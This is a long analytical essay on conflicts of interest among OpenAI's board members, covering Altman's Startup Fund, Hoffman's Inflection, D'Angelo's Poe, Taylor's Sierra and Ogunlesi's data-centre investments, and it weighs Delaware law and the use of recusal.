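Altman's statement that he had no financial interest in OpenAI was probably accurate under the equity test that OpenAI used at the time. The fund's known investments were in other companies, so owning its general partner was not the same as owning equity in OpenAI. A class action filed in June 2023 alleged that the fund had supplied OpenAI's for-profit partnership with its initial funding and that some of the fund's investors thereby got a stake in OpenAI. The first allegation is very hard to believe, because the partnership is two years older than the fund. Toner's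 complaint makes more sense as one about independence. A director who calls himself independent should mention that he personally controls a fund carrying the company's name.

### Can there be a conflict without a profit?

The best argument that there was no conflict is that Altman was only a nominee, someone who holds legal title on another's behalf. A nominee who gets no fee and follows instructions has nothing to gain. Lawyers often set up such arrangements, normally with a written agreement that requires the nominee to hand over the property on request.

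There is no public agreement that would have prevented Altman from keeping the fund if he had stayed fired, and OpenAI did not answer when Axios asked whether one existed. For several days in November 2023, he was neither an OpenAI director nor its chief executive, yet he still legally controlled a fund with OpenAI's name and Microsoft's money. If the dispute had lasted, the fund would have given him some bargaining power over the board. Reuters also reported that he made the fund's investment decisions, which goes beyond holding legal title.

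A person who makes those decisions has obligations to the investors. Suppose the fund owns 10 percent of a legal software company that pays OpenAI $50 million a year to use its models, and the company asks for a 20 percent discount. If OpenAI agreed, it would lose $10 million a year and the software company would save the same amount, which would make the fund's shares more valuable. Altman would gain nothing personally either way, but his duty to get OpenAI a good price would still conflict with his duty to get the fund's limited partners a good return. One of those partners, Microsoft, was also OpenAI's most important investor.

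Choosing investments also brings influence, because founders are likely to be grateful to the person who gave them money, publicity and early access to OpenAI's models. Altman was an active startup investor himself. He could have used the fund to support a company he already owned shares in, since new investment at a higher price would make his stake more valuable. Or he could have steered the most promising startups to Hydrazine, his own venture firm, where he could share in the profits, and left the rest to the OpenAI fund.

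There is no evidence that he did either. Harvey, Cursor, Ambience, the video editor Descript and the language app Speak were five of the fund's best-known investments, and none is among the nine companies on the list from the Musk trial. Harvey and Speak built their products on OpenAI's models, so they would presumably have been on that list if Altman had held a stake. This is only mildly reassuring, because five companies are a small part of the portfolio. F4 Fund's *OpenAI Startup Fund Research*, an investor directory, counted 44 investments by November 2025, many made after he gave up control.

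Under Delaware's rule, formal control is enough to make a transaction interested, so OpenAI arguably entered into one when it gave the fund its name and promised the fund's startups early access. According to Toner, the other directors did not know that Altman owned the fund. If so, any approval they gave would not protect the deal, and OpenAI would have to defend it as fair. That defense might succeed, since the fund promoted OpenAI's products and put none of OpenAI's money at risk.

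Altman probably had a conflict of interest, though a milder one than at Helion, where an overpayment by OpenAI would have made him richer. Disclosure would have dealt with most of it. If the board had heard in 2021 about this temporary, unpaid arrangement, it would very likely have agreed, perhaps after asking for a written promise to hand the fund over.

### What the directors knew when they dismissed him

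The directors knew about Altman's stake in Helion, but the Journal later reported that some of those who voted to remove him felt poorly informed about his other investments. The New York Times, as quoted by Nongaap, reported that some directors worried he was using the Startup Fund to "skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure".

A month after the dismissal, an OpenAI spokeswoman gave Fortune (2023) a quite different account. She said that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments" and followed a process for managing potential conflicts. "Occasional" seems a poor description, since he had stakes in hundreds of startups. Fortune also reported that the University of Michigan had made two of its largest venture capital commitments ever to Hydrazine's funds, so Altman was also managing other people's money outside OpenAI. The spokeswoman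 may have been describing what he told the new board, which had taken over by then. If she meant the old board, her statement contradicts what its members have said.

Altman's investments do not seem to have been the main reason for his dismissal. OpenAI announced on 17 November 2023 that it was dismissing him because he had not been consistently candid with the board. The announcement did not mention conflicts of interest. In her podcast interview, Toner gave the fund as one example among several. She also said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that he tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. Sutskever, the fourth director who voted against him, had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. He testified in 2025 that it accused Altman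 of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a breakdown in trust.

The fund probably mattered most because the directors found out about it in the months before senior colleagues complained to them about Altman's honesty. By then they knew of an important fact he had left out, and OpenAI had changed its explanation when they asked again. This would have made the complaints easier to believe. If the fund had been the only problem, the directors could have told Altman to transfer it to someone else, as he did four months after they dismissed him.

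## Directors with rival or customer AI companies: Hoffman, D'Angelo and Taylor

Before it dismissed Altman, the board was troubled by other directors' interests as well as his. Toner testified in a 2025 deposition that between the summer of 2022 and April 2023 the directors talked several times about which ties to other AI companies were acceptable. Many directors and potential recruits had such ties. The board agreed that a director should not be closely involved with a company that trained its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) describes this testimony, which is part of the unsealed court evidence.

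That limit rules out Hoffman's role at Inflection. It allows D'Angelo's role at Quora and Taylor's at Sierra, because both companies mainly build products on other developers' models.

| | Hoffman | D'Angelo | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with OpenAI | Inflection made rival models and a chatbot; Greylock backed OpenAI customers | Quora's Poe is a rival chatbot app and a large customer | Sierra is a customer and sells AI agents to businesses |
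| Disclosure | Colleagues knew by October 2022; public post in March 2023 | The board knew, according to Altman | Public interview in February 2024 |
| Remedy | Resignation | Recusal "when appropriate" | Promise of recusal |
| Who chose it | Hoffman, by his own account; Altman, according to Semafor | The board, after Altman proposed removal | Taylor announced it himself |

### What a rival or a customer can gain

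A director who also runs a rival can use OpenAI's confidential plans to help that company. Suppose the board hears in June that OpenAI will halve its prices in September. The director then has a reason to sign customers to annual contracts before the price cut. She could do this without copying anything or casting a vote, and it would be hard to prove that she acted on what she heard.

Toner said that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to its board, which then included Hoffman and D'Angelo, in the summer of 2022, more than six months before the public could use it. Just knowing how good the next model would be was useful to anyone deciding what kind of AI product to build.

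A director who runs a company that buys from OpenAI can seek advantages such as a lower price, early use of a new model, or priority when computing capacity is short. This matters most to a company that resells the models. Suppose it charges subscribers $20 a month, pays $12 of that to model developers and spends $6 on everything else, leaving a $2 profit. A 10 percent discount from the developers saves $1.20 and raises the profit by 60 percent. The director wouldn't have to mention the discount at a board meeting, because OpenAI's sales staff would know that the head of the company asking for it was on the board.

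One company can be both a customer and a rival, if it uses OpenAI's models to build something that OpenAI also sells.

Delaware law does not flatly forbid directors to compete with their own corporation, but the doctrine of corporate opportunity restricts them. Roughly, a director may not take a business opportunity for herself if the corporation could afford it, it is in the corporation's line of business, the corporation has some interest in it, and taking it would conflict with her duties. Offering the opportunity to the board first makes a director's legal risk much lower. Sierra is the easiest of the three companies to defend because Taylor was already setting it up when he joined OpenAI's board, whereas Hoffman and D'Angelo both started AI ventures while they were directors.

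### Hoffman, Inflection and Microsoft

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had invested in OpenAI and advised it since 2015. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Greylock, Hoffman's venture capital firm, incubated Inflection. The company trained its own language models and built a chatbot called Pi, so it was on course to compete with OpenAI in models and products.

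Altman and Sutskever discussed Hoffman's co-founding of Inflection in messages in October 2022. Sutskever felt "betrayed by him founding a direct competitor", and said Hoffman had told him at the time that he couldn't imagine Sutskever would object. Altman wrote that Hoffman had supported OpenAI when no one else would, had been instrumental in its first deal with Microsoft, and was generally a good board member. He thought Hoffman cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection, but had made a careless decision because he liked the status of being a co-founder.

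So Hoffman had not hidden Inflection, at least from these colleagues. In the same exchange, Altman suggested that OpenAI was now strong enough to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back its competitors. Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, whether he would invest in OpenAI on that condition. They were considering a stricter rule for outside investors than the company was applying to Hoffman, one of its own directors, even though outside investors would normally see little of OpenAI's plans.

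Hoffman announced on 3 March 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board, mainly because of a possible conflict of interest involving its customers. Reuters reported that Greylock was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, such as Tome, which made presentation software. According to NECN, which carried CNBC's report, Hoffman had begun to wonder whether his seat might "potentially look like it's leading to differential economic advancement". People might suspect that OpenAI treated Greylock's companies better than their competitors. He said that OpenAI had been careful to avoid conflicts so far and that he was acting before any problem arose. His post also mentioned Inflection.

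Eight months later, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave a different account, reporting that Altman had asked Hoffman to go and was adamant about it. Hoffman played down his part in Inflection, telling people he had created it largely to help Suleyman. Semafor relied on unnamed sources and published the story two days after Altman's dismissal, when people on every side had reasons to talk to reporters. Altman did not respond to its questions, and Hoffman declined to comment.

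The October messages make Semafor's account more believable, because they show that at least one colleague was already angry about Inflection. They also show Altman defending Hoffman, so he must have changed his mind if Semafor is right. He may have done so because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022 and which became its best-known product within weeks. A director who was about to launch another chatbot was a much bigger problem in March than in October. Most likely, Altman wanted Hoffman out because of Inflection, and Hoffman gave a public reason that was true but less awkward for both of them.

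Semafor's reporter thought that letting Hoffman go was a mistake. He did not run Inflection from day to day, and its failure would barely have affected his fortune or reputation, so he had little incentive to leak secrets or sabotage OpenAI. He also had long experience with management disputes, which the remaining directors would soon need. The board shrank from nine members to six in the months after he left, and Semafor suggested that he might have had the stature to stop Altman's dismissal.

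This defence addresses deliberate misconduct, but a director's conflict can matter even if he leaks nothing on purpose. Hoffman knew about OpenAI's plans, and any advice he gave Suleyman would have drawn on that knowledge whether he meant it to or not. Inflection was also a substantial company, having raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. Hoffman's departure was the right result under the limit the directors were working out. If Altman forced it, though, the process was poor, because the board is supposed to supervise the chief executive, and he should not choose which directors to remove.

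Hoffman had a second conflict because he also sat on Microsoft's board, and his resignation solved it only on OpenAI's side. OpenAI and Microsoft began negotiating a $10 billion investment in the summer of 2022, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, and completed it over the following months. For most of that time, Hoffman owed loyalty to both companies. Altman's remark that Hoffman had been helpful on Microsoft matters suggests that OpenAI valued the connection, but it doesn't show whether Hoffman recused himself from either board's decision on the investment.

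He remained a director of Microsoft after March 2023, and its Copilot assistants competed with Pi. Douglas Chia warned in Meyer's December 2023 article that such conflicts become riskier when the larger company buys the smaller one, because anyone who dislikes the deal can sue and point to the directors who gained. Three months later Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and reportedly agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology.

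Antitrust law would probably not have forced Hoffman off OpenAI's board. The Clayton Act, a US statute, forbids one person to be a director of two competing corporations. The ban extends to private corporations above a certain size, although Meyer wrote that it applies only to publicly traded companies. But the Act makes an exception where competing sales are very small, and Inflection had almost nothing to sell when Hoffman left OpenAI because it had not yet released Pi.

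### D'Angelo and Poe

Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, a website where people answer each other's questions. Its app Poe lets a subscriber choose among chatbots from several companies for one monthly fee. Poe sends each question to the chosen model, whose developer charges Quora by the amount of text. Quora keeps the rest of the fee.

Quora began testing Poe in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opened it to the public in February 2023. Two months later Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. Toner testified that this surprised her. Poe used other companies' models and Quora was not training its own, so D'Angelo was clearly within the limit the directors had discussed.

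She said so by email, and Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's position as both a customer and a director was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI. Other directors questioned this or asked for more detail. Toner persuaded Altman by telephone to talk to D'Angelo about the problem before anyone removed him. She later learned that Altman had either never had the conversation or had said only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

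Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director since seeing GPT-4. She was one of the directors who later dismissed Altman, so her reading of his motives isn't neutral. But Brockman confirmed the main facts at the trial. According to WIRED's *'I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me,' OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, he said he had supported D'Angelo's removal, or at least a partial recusal, after Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT.

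Brockman had a reasonable point, because OpenAI's staff would find it hard to treat a director as an ordinary customer. If D'Angelo complained about slow service or asked for a new feature, an employee could not easily tell whether he was speaking for Quora or the board. The usual solution is to have someone else at Quora handle the account and keep D'Angelo out of board decisions about prices and chatbots. Removing him was a drastic first step. Altman's own position also weakened the case, because he was chairing Helion that April and had recommended it to the same board a few months earlier.

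The complaint about Anthropic, if Toner heard correctly, is harder to justify. Reselling several companies' models gives users more choice and has little to do with whether D'Angelo could judge OpenAI's affairs fairly, though OpenAI may well have disliked it for commercial reasons.

D'Angelo kept his seat after the dispute and went on asking questions. Toner said that a conversation D'Angelo had at a dinner that summer led the board to discover who owned the Startup Fund.

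### Did Poe's rivalry with OpenAI decide the vote?

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, many people blamed the decision on D'Angelo's conflict of interest. Marcus, in *not consistently candid*, called this a "wildly popular opinion on X".

In late October 2023 Quora announced that it would pay people who created bots on Poe, starting with those whose bots attracted new subscribers. A creator could make a bot by writing instructions for an existing model, for example to act as a patient maths tutor. Less than two weeks later, on 6 November, OpenAI announced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users could make in much the same way. It planned a store for them and said that it would later pay their makers too. OpenAI was one of Poe's main suppliers, and its very similar product had a far larger audience. On 17 November D'Angelo and three colleagues dismissed OpenAI's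 chief executive.

His vote also mattered. The Verge (2026) reports that Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley all signed the document on 16 November. Four was the smallest possible majority on the six-member board, so Altman would very probably have stayed if D'Angelo had refused. It is therefore not enough to reply that three others agreed with him.

But the other three directors still matter, because the theory has to explain how the proposal to dismiss Altman reached D'Angelo, and it came from inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, passed material to Sutskever, who put it in his memo to the independent directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he says he kept the discussions from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had no known interest in Poe, and he was putting about $4 billion of vested OpenAI equity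 at risk. The complaints also fit what the directors have said since. According to Fortune (2024), Toner told an interviewer in May 2024 that all four had stopped believing what Altman told them. McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the decision, and none involved GPTs or Poe.

The theory also does not easily explain what D'Angelo would have gained. OpenAI had already announced GPTs, and the board chose Murati as interim chief executive. She had helped build OpenAI's products and had no evident reason to cancel GPTs. Quora also needed OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had collapsed, Poe would have lost some of its most popular bots, though Anthropic's models might have replaced them.

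The board's next actions also fit the theory badly. Over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Sutskever testified that none of the others opposed the idea. Quora bought models from both companies. A reseller normally wants its suppliers to compete on price, so a director thinking mainly of Poe should have objected.

Altman (2023) defended D'Angelo on X at the end of November, after returning as chief executive. He wrote that D'Angelo had always been clear with the board about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate, and had offered to leave if the board ever thought it necessary. He added that Quora was a large customer of OpenAI and that "we found it helpful to have customer representation on our Board".

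Altman's statement deserves some weight because it helped someone who had just voted to dismiss him. But Altman had to work with D'Angelo, the only one of the four who stayed on the board after the settlement, and he wanted to calm staff and customers. He also left out that he had tried to remove D'Angelo seven months earlier over the same conflict, so a reader of the post would have assumed that he had been content with the arrangement all along. The two accounts could both be true, since D'Angelo may have offered to leave if the board wanted him to, and in April it did not.

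Disclosure and recusal can't show what D'Angelo was thinking when he voted. He may have been annoyed about GPTs, and if he knew about the April email, he also had a personal grievance. Neither would make the other directors' complaints untrue. He would very likely have voted the same way if Quora had never built Poe, because directors without that interest considered the same complaints and reached the same decision.

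D'Angelo's conflict has continued since then. WIRED reported that he was still on the board in May 2026, and OpenAI counts him as independent. Quora isn't known to train frontier models, so he would still be within the limit Toner described. Poe's appeal is that it puts several developers' models in one place, but those developers also sell their own chat subscriptions. D'Angelo therefore still has an interest in two of OpenAI's most basic commercial decisions: what it charges other companies for its models, and how much it reserves for ChatGPT.

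### Taylor and Sierra

Bret Taylor was already preparing to launch a company when he became OpenAI's chair during the November 2023 settlement. He had been joint chief executive of the business software firm Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board while Musk was buying it. He and his co-founder Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, introduced the new company, Sierra, in February 2024. It had raised $110 million from the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Benchmark.

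Sierra sells AI agents that handle customer service for businesses. If a shopper writes to a retailer about shoes that don't fit, the agent can find the order, check the retailer's return rules and arrange an exchange. Language models from OpenAI and other developers interpret the request and write the replies. Sierra supplies the connections to the retailer's systems and the controls that keep the agent within the rules.

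Robison (2024), in *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*, asked Taylor about the conflict at the launch. Taylor said he saw no inherent problem, because his work at OpenAI was "really not around day-to-day operations but governance" and Sierra was a customer of OpenAI that was not trying to build artificial general intelligence. He said he would recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap."

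His defence matched the previous board's limit, which applied only to directors whose companies trained rival models. That limit was sensible in early 2024, when OpenAI sold ChatGPT and access to its models and left most specialised business products to its customers.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Sierra's market. In October 2025 it released AgentKit, a set of tools for building agents. A company can lay out the steps its agent should follow and put the chat window on its website. A retailer with good programmers can use AgentKit to make a customer-service agent without paying Sierra. Many retailers would still prefer to buy a finished service from a specialist, so the products are partial substitutes, but Sierra has less to sell as OpenAI's tools do more of the work.

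Taylor still held both positions that month, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chairman Says a Dot-Com-Like Bust Wouldn't Be All Bad* (2025) profiled him. Investors had valued Sierra at $10 billion a few weeks earlier. He therefore had much more money at stake in OpenAI's decisions about business agents than when he made his promise.

Taken literally, the promise now covers any board discussion of OpenAI's model prices, its plans for business agents, or the purchase of a company that makes them, since each has a potential for overlap. It may also cover decisions about which customers get early access to a new model, because Sierra's competitors are customers too. If Taylor leaves the room for all of this, OpenAI loses its chair for some of its most important commercial discussions, but if he leaves only when customer service is on the agenda, the promise is weaker than it sounded. OpenAI hasn't published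 a list of the decisions he has sat out.

For a chair's recusal to work, another director would also have to control the agenda for items that affect Sierra, because the chair usually helps decide what the board discusses and when. Otherwise Taylor could postpone a plan for a competing product without voting on it.

The Clayton Act's ban on shared directors is more relevant to Taylor than it was to Hoffman, because OpenAI Group is a corporation and both it and Taylor's company, Sierra, now have large sales. Taylor would probably be protected by an exception for cases where competing sales are less than 2 percent of either company's total. OpenAI's revenue was roughly $13 billion in 2025, so it could have sold about $260 million of products that compete with Sierra's and still qualified.

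McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could make disinterested decisions about Altman, who had proposed him for the board before the dismissal. As she remembered it, D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor then, and Taylor may have told him that he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him. She said she was unsure of the details, but if Taylor did volunteer this, it was to his credit. D'Angelo knew about these connections and still agreed to serve with him. The friendship may matter more than Sierra because a chair who is close to the chief executive has to judge that executive's conflicts as well as his own.

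### Zilis, Karnofsky and family ties

Two earlier directors had conflicts through their families. Shivon Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021, while she was on the board. They agreed to keep his paternity confidential, and she told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, after a news outlet told her it was about to publish the story, as Local News Matters reported. Several directors wanted her to leave. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever persuaded them to let her stay because she helped manage Musk's frustrations with OpenAI, and that the board voted on it. She left in 2023, after Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said she had used her position to pass information to Musk. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him once she was a director. Holden Karnofsky, whose tie was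 public, is married to Daniela Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He left OpenAI's board that year, apparently for that reason.

These ties could matter even without a contract between OpenAI and xAI or Anthropic, so Delaware's rule for interested transactions would not have covered them. Strangely, the board kept Zilis because it valued the same relationship that created her conflict.

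### The case against relying on recusal

If Nell Minow is right that AI touches every part of a company's strategy, a director with a competing AI business must either miss most of the board's work or take part with a conflict. Meyer asked her mainly about the boards of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, but her reasoning applies at least as well to OpenAI. She concluded that each director should decide which company has priority and give up the other seat to someone independent. Charles Elson, a governance specialist at the University of Delaware, agreed that "you cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit", and said the argument for leaving grows with the potential competition.

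Recusal worked at Apple while the company's overlap with Google was small, but failed as the overlap grew. Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive and an Apple director when Google entered the smartphone business, and Apple first tried having him recuse himself. When he left the board in 2009, Steve Jobs explained that Schmidt would have had to miss ever larger parts of its meetings as Google moved into more of Apple's markets.

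Minow's argument is right about Inflection, which needed the same researchers, chips and users as OpenAI, but it is too broad for some other companies. A customer such as Sierra has no special interest in how the Foundation spends its money on health research, or in whether OpenAI delays a dangerous model, as long as Sierra can keep using the current ones. Taylor can judge those questions about as well as anyone. Elson's sliding scale suits customers better than a flat ban, provided someone other than the director periodically measures the overlap.

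The usual reply to Minow is that few people understand AI and most of them work in the industry. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, told Meyer that a board also has to ask whether it trusts a director from the industry not to misuse what they learn. He said California has long favored letting knowledge spread between companies, so it does not enforce noncompete agreements. He admitted that such closeness between companies can also encourage monopolies and financial bubbles.

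California's rule about employees who join a competitor doesn't help a director much. Those employees stop hearing their former company's plans when they leave, but a director who holds both jobs keeps learning about new plans at board meetings.

OpenAI's search for directors shows that scarcity is only part of the explanation. Before it dismissed Altman, the board considered adding one of four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that the directors were deadlocked, partly because Altman was stalling, and that he generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, and Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI in 2023, but none of the four ran a company that bought from OpenAI or sold a competing chatbot. OpenAI eventually appointed Christiano in 2026.

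OpenAI doesn't require all its directors to have AI expertise. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, describes the July 2026 appointments of Vélez and Vince as adding Wall Street pedigree before a possible stock-market listing. The board can get technical knowledge from OpenAI's staff and one or two specialists without conflicts of interest, so it needs a director who runs an AI company less than it did in 2023. Sierra also competes with OpenAI more than it did when Taylor made his promise.

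## Directors whose firms finance data centres and power

Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, runs an investment firm that owns data centres and power companies. OpenAI plans to spend heavily on computing and electricity, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, put the total at $665 billion. Spending on that scale can push up rents and prices across the sector, so Ogunlesi's firm could profit from OpenAI's growth without signing a contract with it.

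Altman's Helion shares create a narrower incentive. If OpenAI's directors had to decide whether to rent 5 or 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and then from whom, a director who owned a third of one data centre company would care mostly about the choice of landlord, because he would gain little if another company won the contract. But a director whose employer owned dozens of data centres would gain from the larger order whoever won it, because it would leave less empty space for everyone else to rent. She would still have a conflict over the size of the order if she left the room only while the board picked the landlord.

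Delaware's rule on interested transactions works well for decisions about which landlord OpenAI leases data centres from. It is hard to apply to decisions about how much capacity OpenAI leases, because the director would benefit through market prices and many other investors would share the benefit.

### Ogunlesi, BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners

Ogunlesi co-founded Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) in 2006, after 23 years at the investment bank Credit Suisse. GIP raises money from large investors and buys assets such as airports, ports and power plants. Its portfolio included Gatwick airport and the Port of Melbourne when he joined OpenAI's board, according to Reuters' *Private equity investor Adebayo Ogunlesi joins OpenAI’s board* (2025). BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, completed its purchase of GIP in October 2024. NBC Miami's *OpenAI adds BlackRock exec Adebayo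 Ogunlesi to board of directors* put the price at $12 billion. BlackRock paid mostly in its own shares, so Ogunlesi very likely owns a lot of BlackRock stock.

BlackRock then elected Ogunlesi to its own board as a non-independent director. He still heads GIP and is also a senior managing director of BlackRock and a member of its global executive committee, according to BlackRock's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). BlackRock counts 16 of its 19 board nominees as independent. The three exceptions are Ogunlesi, chief executive Larry Fink and president Robert Kapito.

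OpenAI calls Ogunlesi independent, but BlackRock does not. The two descriptions are compatible because each company is judging his ties to itself. He still owes loyalty to BlackRock as both an executive and a director, and he can vote on OpenAI's data centre contracts because he sits on OpenAI Group's board as well as the Foundation's.

In September 2024, four months before OpenAI appointed Adebayo Ogunlesi to its board, BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX started what is now the AI Infrastructure Partnership. It invests in data centres and the energy supplies they need. BlackRock (2025) announced the following March that Nvidia, already the partnership's technical adviser, and Musk's company xAI were joining, though some later accounts, including ESG Dive's, count Nvidia among the founders. The partnership wants to raise $30 billion from investors, which could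 support up to $100 billion of investment with borrowing.

OpenAI was not among the members BlackRock named, although Microsoft and Nvidia both supply and invest in OpenAI. xAI's membership also gives Ogunlesi a tie to a rival whose owner was suing OpenAI at the time. That tie is much weaker than Hoffman's to Inflection, because the partnership finances buildings and doesn't develop AI models. Still, xAI would be very interested to know how much computing capacity OpenAI plans to buy.

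The partnership's first investment was in Aligned Data Centers, a developer based in Dallas. Aligned Data Centers (2025) announced in October 2025 that the partnership, MGX and GIP had agreed to buy the whole company. The purchase closed on 21 July 2026 and valued Aligned at about $40 billion, including debt. According to Aligned Data Centers (2026), the company has 51 campuses with more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity, some of it still planned, and the buyers committed another $5 billion for expansion.

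GIP was already investing in data centres and electricity before Ogunlesi had access to OpenAI's plans, so the Aligned purchase can be explained without inside information. GIP and the investment firm KKR bought the data centre company CyrusOne in 2022. In 2024, GIP and the investment arm of Canada's national pension plan agreed to buy Allete, which owns the utility Minnesota Power. Minnesota's regulators approved that purchase in October 2025.

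### Four ways the firms could benefit

| Route | How BlackRock or GIP would gain | Known transaction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rents space from a GIP company | Rent, and a higher value for the company | None |
| OpenAI buys electricity from a GIP company | Sales of power | None |
| OpenAI raises money from a BlackRock fund | Fees, and profits on OpenAI shares | BlackRock funds invested in March 2026 |
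| OpenAI's commitments raise prices across the sector | Higher rents and asset values | The benefit doesn't require one |

Aligned named no tenants when it announced the sale. OpenAI (2026) named Oracle, SBE and SoftBank as its data centre partners that March. But OpenAI also buys computing from cloud companies including Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. Any of them could rent a building from Aligned and pass the cost on to OpenAI, whose directors might never learn that Aligned was the landlord. To find out, they would have to ask Ogunlesi which companies rent space in GIP's data centres, as well as whether GIP deals with OpenAI.

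OpenAI can also get electricity indirectly from a GIP utility, through a cloud company that buys it. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, and the energy company NextEra have agreed to work with the AI Infrastructure Partnership. Neither belongs to GIP, so an OpenAI contract with either one would not by itself be a deal with Ogunlesi's firm.

The one documented transaction is an investment in OpenAI. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round and listed "affiliated funds of BlackRock" among the investors. Ogunlesi had an actual conflict if he took part in the board's decision, since buyers want a low share price and OpenAI wants a high one. If the price was 10 percent below the shares' real value, each $1 billion invested bought shares worth

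$1 billion ÷ 0.9 ≈ $1.11 billion

and the extra $110 million or so came at the expense of existing shareholders, including the charity.

There is no evidence that the price was too low. OpenAI named more than two dozen investors, and BlackRock's funds did not lead the round, so they probably accepted a price others had negotiated. Most of any gain would also go to BlackRock's clients. But MGX, GIP's partner in the Aligned purchase, was one of the lead investors. OpenAI did not say how much BlackRock's funds invested or whether Ogunlesi voted.

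BlackRock's holding in OpenAI could grow if OpenAI goes public. Index funds buy shares in nearly every large listed company, so BlackRock's would probably become significant shareholders. That would give BlackRock a reason to want OpenAI to spend carefully, which would partly offset its interest in high infrastructure prices. OpenAI had not decided on the timing of a listing when it filed its paperwork in June, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

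The benefit from higher prices across the sector is the hardest to measure. If OpenAI's commitments raised Aligned's value by 5 percent, its owners would gain $2 billion. If the fund managers took the usual 20 percent of the whole gain, their part would be

0.20 × $2 billion = $400 million

Altman's Helion shares would gain about as much if investors valued Helion 10 percent higher. He would own that entire gain, whereas several firms would split the $400 million from Aligned, and Ogunlesi would personally receive only part of GIP's share. OpenAI also competes for data-centre space with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, so a single vote by its board probably wouldn't move prices much.

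### Would an infrastructure investor favour expansion?

OpenAI chose Ogunlesi for his knowledge of infrastructure finance, the business that creates his conflict of interest. The company said his advice would be "invaluable as we navigate the global transformation of AI infrastructure", and Reuters reported that he would advise on getting access to that infrastructure.

OpenAI needs such advice. In March 2026 it was taking in $2 billion a month. At that rate, $665 billion is nearly 28 years of revenue. Suppose a developer offers OpenAI a building for 15 years at $1 billion a year, or for five years at $1.2 billion a year. The longer lease saves $1 billion over the first five years, but if OpenAI no longer needs the building after that, it still owes $10 billion. A director who has negotiated for landlords can tell the board which terms landlords will give up and how lenders will view the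 commitment. The other directors in January 2025 included computer scientists, a doctor, a lawyer and a retired general. None had made a career of financing infrastructure.

Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) points out that the charity's endowment consists of a stake in one company, which is hard to sell and must eventually become money for grants. As a financier, Ogunlesi can help with that, but this creates another potential conflict. If the charity sold $10 billion of shares, it would need somewhere to invest the proceeds, and BlackRock would be an obvious candidate to manage them. At a fee of 0.2 percent, BlackRock would earn $20 million a year. No such contract is known.

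A director whose firm finances data centres or power may judge OpenAI's plans too favourably because his firm benefits when AI companies build. When Ogunlesi joined the board, he said infrastructure investment would be "key to unlocking AI's full potential". Two months later, speaking for GIP, he described a "need for significant private capital" to support AI's development. He probably believes both statements, but a director in his position can sincerely recommend expansion without knowing how much his business has shaped his opinion.

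GIP doesn't gain from every kind of expansion, though. The owner of a data centre profits when demand grows faster than supply. If OpenAI built its own data centres, it would add to the supply and compete with Aligned for land, equipment and electricians, so GIP would usually do better if OpenAI rented. GIP would also lose money if a tenant signed a long lease and then couldn't pay. An infrastructure investor may therefore be a good judge of whether OpenAI can afford a commitment, but a less reliable judge of whether it should rent or build.

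The conflict bears most directly on OpenAI's mission when the directors consider slowing down. Holding back a dangerous model could leave expensive computing capacity idle and reduce the need for more, which would hurt data centre owners generally. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the main responsibility for such decisions. Inside Philanthropy lists Kolter, D'Angelo and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members, but not Ogunlesi, who could still influence the decision as a member of the full board.

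### No announced recusal

OpenAI did not mention recusal when it announced Ogunlesi's appointment, and he is not known to have publicly promised to recuse himself since. By contrast, Taylor's promise about Sierra was public, as was Christiano's recusal in his government job. Ogunlesi may have made private commitments to the board.

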